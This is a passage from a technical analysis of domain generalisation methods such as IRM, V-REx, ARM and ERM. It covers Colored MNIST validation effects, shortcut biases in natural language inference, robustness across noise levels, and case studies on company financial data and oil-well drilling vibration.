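| V-REx | 72.4 | 72.9 | 10.2 | 51.8 |
| ARM | 82.0 | 76.5 | 10.2 | 56.2 |

The first two columns hardly test invariance. When the 90% environment is held out for testing, the training environments have match rates of 80% and 10%, which average 45%. When the 80% environment is held out, the average is 50%. In both cases colour barely predicts the label in the pooled data, so ERM learns the digit without an invariance penalty and comes close to the digit rule's 75%. Only the third column reproduces the original task, and there every method relies on colour.

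ARM (Adaptive Risk Minimisation) has the best average of the fourteen algorithms, but it also fails in the third column. It computes a summary of the environment from the inputs and passes this to the classifier. This probably explains why it exceeds 75% in the other columns. If training includes both normal and reversed colours, the network can learn to tell from unlabelled images which case applies, and to use colour accordingly. It cannot learn this in the third column, where colour is reversed only in the test.

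A method that solved the original task would raise accuracy in the third column from 10% to 75%. This would add 22 points to the Colored MNIST average but only 3 points to the average over seven datasets.

The scores in the reversed environment depend heavily on the validation data:

| Validation data | ERM | IRM | V-REx | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training environments | 10.0 | 10.2 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
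| Held-out training environment | 10.0 | 23.1 | 10.1 | 10.2 |
| Test environment | 28.7 | 58.5 | 55.2 | 36.8 |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz apply the first and third rules to the same 20 settings. The searches for IRM and V-REx therefore produced networks that relied much less on colour, but pooled validation selected networks that scored 10% instead.

IRM's 23.1% accuracy under the held-out rule is only a weak exception. Its standard error is 10.7 points over three repetitions, and two scores near 10% and one near 49% would give these figures. A model that always gave the same answer would also score 49%.

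Something similar may explain why ERM's other scores fall under the held-out rule, from 71.7% to 50.0% in the 90% environment and from 72.9% to 50.1% in the 80% environment. In the first case, the training environments are at 80% and 10%. A network trained only on the 80% environment learns the colour rule and gets 10% on the other, while one trained only on the 10% environment learns the opposite rule and gets 20%. A network that has barely started training gets 50%, so the rule selects settings under which the network has not learned anything yet.

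### Inserted and natural biases in language

DomainBed contains only images. In *natural language inference*, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Datasets for this task contain well-known shortcuts. For example, negation words in the hypothesis often occur with the label "contradiction", and high word overlap between the two sentences often occurs with "entailment".

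*IRM—when it works and when it doesn't* (Dranker, He and Belinkov, 2021) compares ERM and IRMv1 in three steps, moving from artificial to natural data. The paper refers to shortcuts as biases and describes each by its strength and prevalence. *Strength* is the probability of the associated label when the biased feature is present, and *prevalence* is the share of examples that contain such a feature.

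The first step is a character-based version of Colored MNIST. The premise and hypothesis are single characters, and the label indicates whether they match. In training, some labels are flipped, and an extra character agrees with the label in 80% of examples in one environment and 90% in the other. In the test, the labels are clean and the extra character always indicates the wrong label. ERM scores 85.3% in training and 0% in the test, while IRM scores 75.4% and 100%.

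For the second step, Dranker and colleagues insert a marker word into real sentence pairs from the SNLI dataset. Each label has its own marker, and the correct marker appears in 70% of examples in one training environment and 90% in the other. They use BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text. The table gives accuracies for three rates of correct markers in the test data, along with those of a reference model trained without markers.

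| Training | 80% correct | 33% correct | 0% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No markers (reference) | 90.0 | 89.3 | 88.9 |
| ERM | 93.5 | 85.2 | 79.2 |
| IRM | 92.3 | 87.2 | 83.5 |

When every marker is wrong, IRM recovers about 44% of the accuracy that ERM loses because of the markers. ERM stands to lose less accuracy here than on Colored MNIST, because the sentences alone predict the label about 90% of the time and the markers only 80%. If the sentences fully determined the label, the markers would produce pure covariate shift. Dranker and colleagues also find that ERM seems to catch up with IRM as the training set grows. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization* likewise reports that ERM overtook IRM on large samples under covariate shift.

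The third step uses the biases already present in SNLI and a similar dataset, MNLI. Researchers can't directly set the strength of a natural bias, so Dranker and colleagues first train a model on only the biased feature, such as the hypothesis without its premise. They then divide the examples into three groups. An example is *unbiased* if this model's prediction is highly uncertain, *aligned* if the model confidently predicts the right label, and *misaligned* if it confidently predicts a wrong one.

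Sampling from the three groups produces environments with a chosen strength and prevalence. For example, 700 aligned, 300 misaligned and 220 unbiased examples give a strength of $700/1{,}000=0.7$ and a prevalence of $1{,}000/1{,}220=0.82$. The training environments have strengths of 0.7 and 0.9. The table gives accuracy for the hypothesis bias and macro F1 for the overlap bias. Macro F1 balances precision and recall and gives each class equal weight.

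| Bias | Method | Unbiased | Aligned | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis (SNLI) | ERM | 84.5 | 97.4 | 62.6 ± 1.2 |
| | IRM | 82.6 | 91.4 | 65.1 ± 2.3 |
| Overlap (MNLI) | ERM | 85.2 | 96.7 | 62.7 ± 2.0 |
| | IRM | 83.8 | 95.4 | 64.1 ± 3.9 |

IRM gains 2.5 points on misaligned examples of the hypothesis bias but loses 6.0 on aligned ones. It is therefore more accurate overall on biased examples only if more than 71% of them are misaligned. In the training environments, 10% and 30% were. Dranker and colleagues found that human annotators agreed much less often on the labels of misaligned examples. Some of these labels may be wrong, which would prevent either method from reaching the accuracy it has on the other groups.

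This grouping makes one training environment harder, because 30% of its biased examples are misaligned, compared with 10% in the other. IRM tolerates such a difference, unlike REx, which the study doesn't include.

Dranker and colleagues then vary one factor at a time and measure accuracy on misaligned examples:

- *Prevalence.* IRM improves as more examples contain the bias. With inserted markers, it overtakes ERM only when prevalence is high.
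- *Strength.* As the bias gets stronger, ERM deteriorates. IRM roughly holds its level with inserted markers and deteriorates more slowly than ERM with natural biases.
- *Data size.* With natural biases, ERM is better on small training sets. For the overlap bias, IRM wins only at the largest size.

The effect of prevalence follows from the form of the penalty. If the unbiased examples contribute nothing to IRMv1's gradient, the gradient is proportional to prevalence and the penalty is proportional to the square of prevalence. For the same reliance on the bias, the penalty at the overlap bias's prevalence of 0.52 would then be 40% of the penalty at 0.82.

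Some IRM runs on the smaller natural datasets collapsed to near-chance accuracy even in training. Researchers can detect and discard these runs without test data. It is harder to predict which biases will matter later. IRM did no better than ERM on one outside test set built to expose shortcuts and worse on another, although both sets target the same general kinds of bias.

### Scores at more than one degree of shift

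In the marker experiment, IRM trails ERM by 1.2 points when 80% of the markers are correct and leads by 4.3 when none are. A benchmark with only one of these tests would miss the reversal. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) argues more generally for testing over a range of degrees of shift. It compares ERM with more than 20 domain generalisation algorithms, including IRM and V-REx.

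The NoisyMNIST dataset adds random noise to digits at ten levels, with standard deviations from 0.08 to 0.8 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The networks train on clean and mildly noisy images. Networks that do best at one noise level can lose more than 10% of their accuracy at a slightly higher one. Some algorithms match ERM under mild noise and fail as ERM does under strong noise, while others are far better than ERM under strong noise but worse at other levels. Larger networks reduce these differences but do not remove them.

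ERM and CAD both classify clean digits very accurately, but CAD is the best algorithm at the highest noise level. Maps of the image regions they use show that ERM relies on small local details, which are highly predictive until noise destroys them. This may explain why ERM does worse than CAD at that level. The digit still determines the label, so this is covariate shift as long as the digit is legible, but training included no images with such strong noise.

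Robustness to a strong shift doesn't guarantee robustness to a mild one. On NoisyMNIST, adding very noisy images to the clean training set also improves accuracy at intermediate noise levels. On a version with digits rotated by up to 80 degrees, adding strongly rotated digits can reduce accuracy on slightly rotated ones. On a dataset of darkened, grainy photographs, adding moderately dark images also improves accuracy at intermediate levels, but adding very dark images can reduce accuracy on slightly darkened ones.

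The number of shift levels a benchmark needs to test depends on the type of shift. In Colored MNIST, changing the rate at which colour matches the label only changes the proportions in which two fixed distributions are mixed. A fixed predictor's accuracy is therefore linear in that rate, so two test environments with different rates determine its accuracy at every other rate. Increasing noise does not mix two fixed distributions in this way, so accuracy can drop abruptly between any two tested levels.

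### Testing a representation for invariance

Accuracy at any number of degrees measures the predictions and leaves open whether the representation behind them is invariant. A researcher can test this directly by freezing the representation $\Phi$, fitting the best classifier $w_i$ on top of it in each environment $i$, and measuring what each classifier loses in another environment:

$$D_{i\to j}=R_j(w_i\circ\Phi)-R_j(w_j\circ\Phi).$$

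If one classifier is optimal in every environment, as IRM's constraint requires, every $D_{i\to j}$ is zero. On Colored MNIST with cross-entropy loss, a representation that contains only the colour gives 0.037 from the 80% environment to the 90% environment and 0.044 in the other direction. A representation that contains only the digit group gives zero in both directions. The nonzero values are small, but with 1,000 examples per environment, the underlying difference in how often colour matches the label would be about six standard errors. This check needs no labels from the test environment.

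It can also reveal failures that IRMv1's penalty misses. In Kamath and colleagues' two-bit example with 10% label noise, IRMv1 with a large penalty learns a predictor that uses colour but has zero penalty. When the digit bit is positive and the colour bit is negative, this predictor outputs 0.29. The average label for those inputs is 0.38 in one training environment and 0.50 in the other, so the best classifier on top of the predictor's output differs between environments.

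Invariance alone is not enough for a good score, since a constant representation also passes a direct test of invariance. Under pure covariate shift, the entire image passes too, whether or not the network has learned to use it well. If two environments share no values of $\Phi$, a flexible classifier can fit both, so the test cannot show whether the relation between $\Phi$ and the label is stable. Under covariate shift, a direct test can therefore only supplement measurements of accuracy on the rare inputs.

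### Wells and years as environments

Results are similar on natural data other than images and text. Krueger and colleagues used 37 financial indicators of several thousand companies to predict whether a company's value would rise in the following year. Each year from 2014 to 2018 was an environment. They trained on three years, used a fourth to decide when to stop training and tested on the fifth, which gives 20 possible tasks. Average accuracy was 54.6% for ERM, 55.3% for IRM and 55.5% for REx, with spreads of 5 to 6 points. On individual tasks, IRM and REx differed from ERM but hardly at all from each other.

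A more favourable result comes from oil and gas drilling. Yahia, Figliuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Time Series*, predict how severely a drill bit alternates between sticking and spinning loose. Sensors near the bit can measure this, but they are expensive, and the detailed data arrive only after drilling. The model therefore sees 60 seconds of surface measurements, such as torque and weight on the bit, and predicts

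$$\text{SSI}=\frac{\max\omega-\min\omega}{\bar\omega},$$

where $\omega$ is the bit's rotation speed during that minute and $\bar\omega$ its average. Each well is an environment, and the three test wells come from fields that the training data do not include.

Yahia and colleagues compare a standard recurrent network with IRM and DANN-style adversarial training across wells. Adversarial training performs 10% better than the standard network, and IRM performs 8% better. They also report that severe events are detected 60% of the time, against 20% for the standard network. An operator would probably care more about that difference than about the average error.

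The theory behind Yahia and colleagues' adversarial method assumes covariate shift, with the same function from surface data to the index in every well. If this were exactly true, IRM's constraint would not exclude the ordinary optimum. But they also mention rock properties and bit wear, which are unknown or change during drilling. Two wells could therefore have the same surface readings but different vibrations below, which would be concept shift. Their comparison cannot separate the effect of concept shift from that of limited data.

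Model selection was difficult here too. Yahia and colleagues validated on wells held out from training, and found that the choice of wells strongly affected both the error and the preferred settings. They tried three splits, each with two validation wells. The split with the lowest error also had the most training data, about 354,000 sequences against 218,000 and 151,000 in the others. A low validation error could therefore reflect easier wells or a better-trained model.

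Yahia and colleagues did not use the three test wells for tuning, which makes this a fairer test than the original Colored MNIST experiment. But they chose the shared settings using the adversarial model, so that model's lead of two percentage points over IRM is only weak evidence that it is better. One test well also supplies 74% of the test sequences, and the other two come from a single field. The study does not include REx.

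### What pretraining changes

On natural images, the choice of pretrained network has mattered more than the choice between ERM and an invariance penalty. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ERM on ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50, both pretrained on ImageNet, and report an average gain of 3.7 points from the larger network. That average includes the two MNIST datasets, for which the network didn't change. On the five natural datasets alone, the gain is about 5 points, more than any of the fourteen algorithms adds to ERM's average. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest that a pretrained network's accuracy on ImageNet largely determines how well it generalises.

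Pretrained models may also be fragile under unusual shifts. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* reports that CLIP, a model pretrained on a very large collection of images and captions, adapts to many new tasks with high and sometimes near-perfect accuracy on the training distribution. But even a mild shift can reduce CLIP's accuracy disproportionately more than that of a network trained from scratch if that kind of shift was rare in pretraining. Training CLIP further on examples of the shift makes it considerably more robust in general.

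Adaptation of this kind needs data from the new conditions, which domain generalisation assumes the researcher does not have. In practice, that assumption is often too strict. Yahia and colleagues improved their models further by fine-tuning them on a small number of labelled sequences from the new well. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz make a similar point about PACS, noting that the easiest approach for someone who wanted to classify cartoons would be to collect a few labelled ones. Even a small labelled sample can show whether a feature's relationship with the label has reversed.
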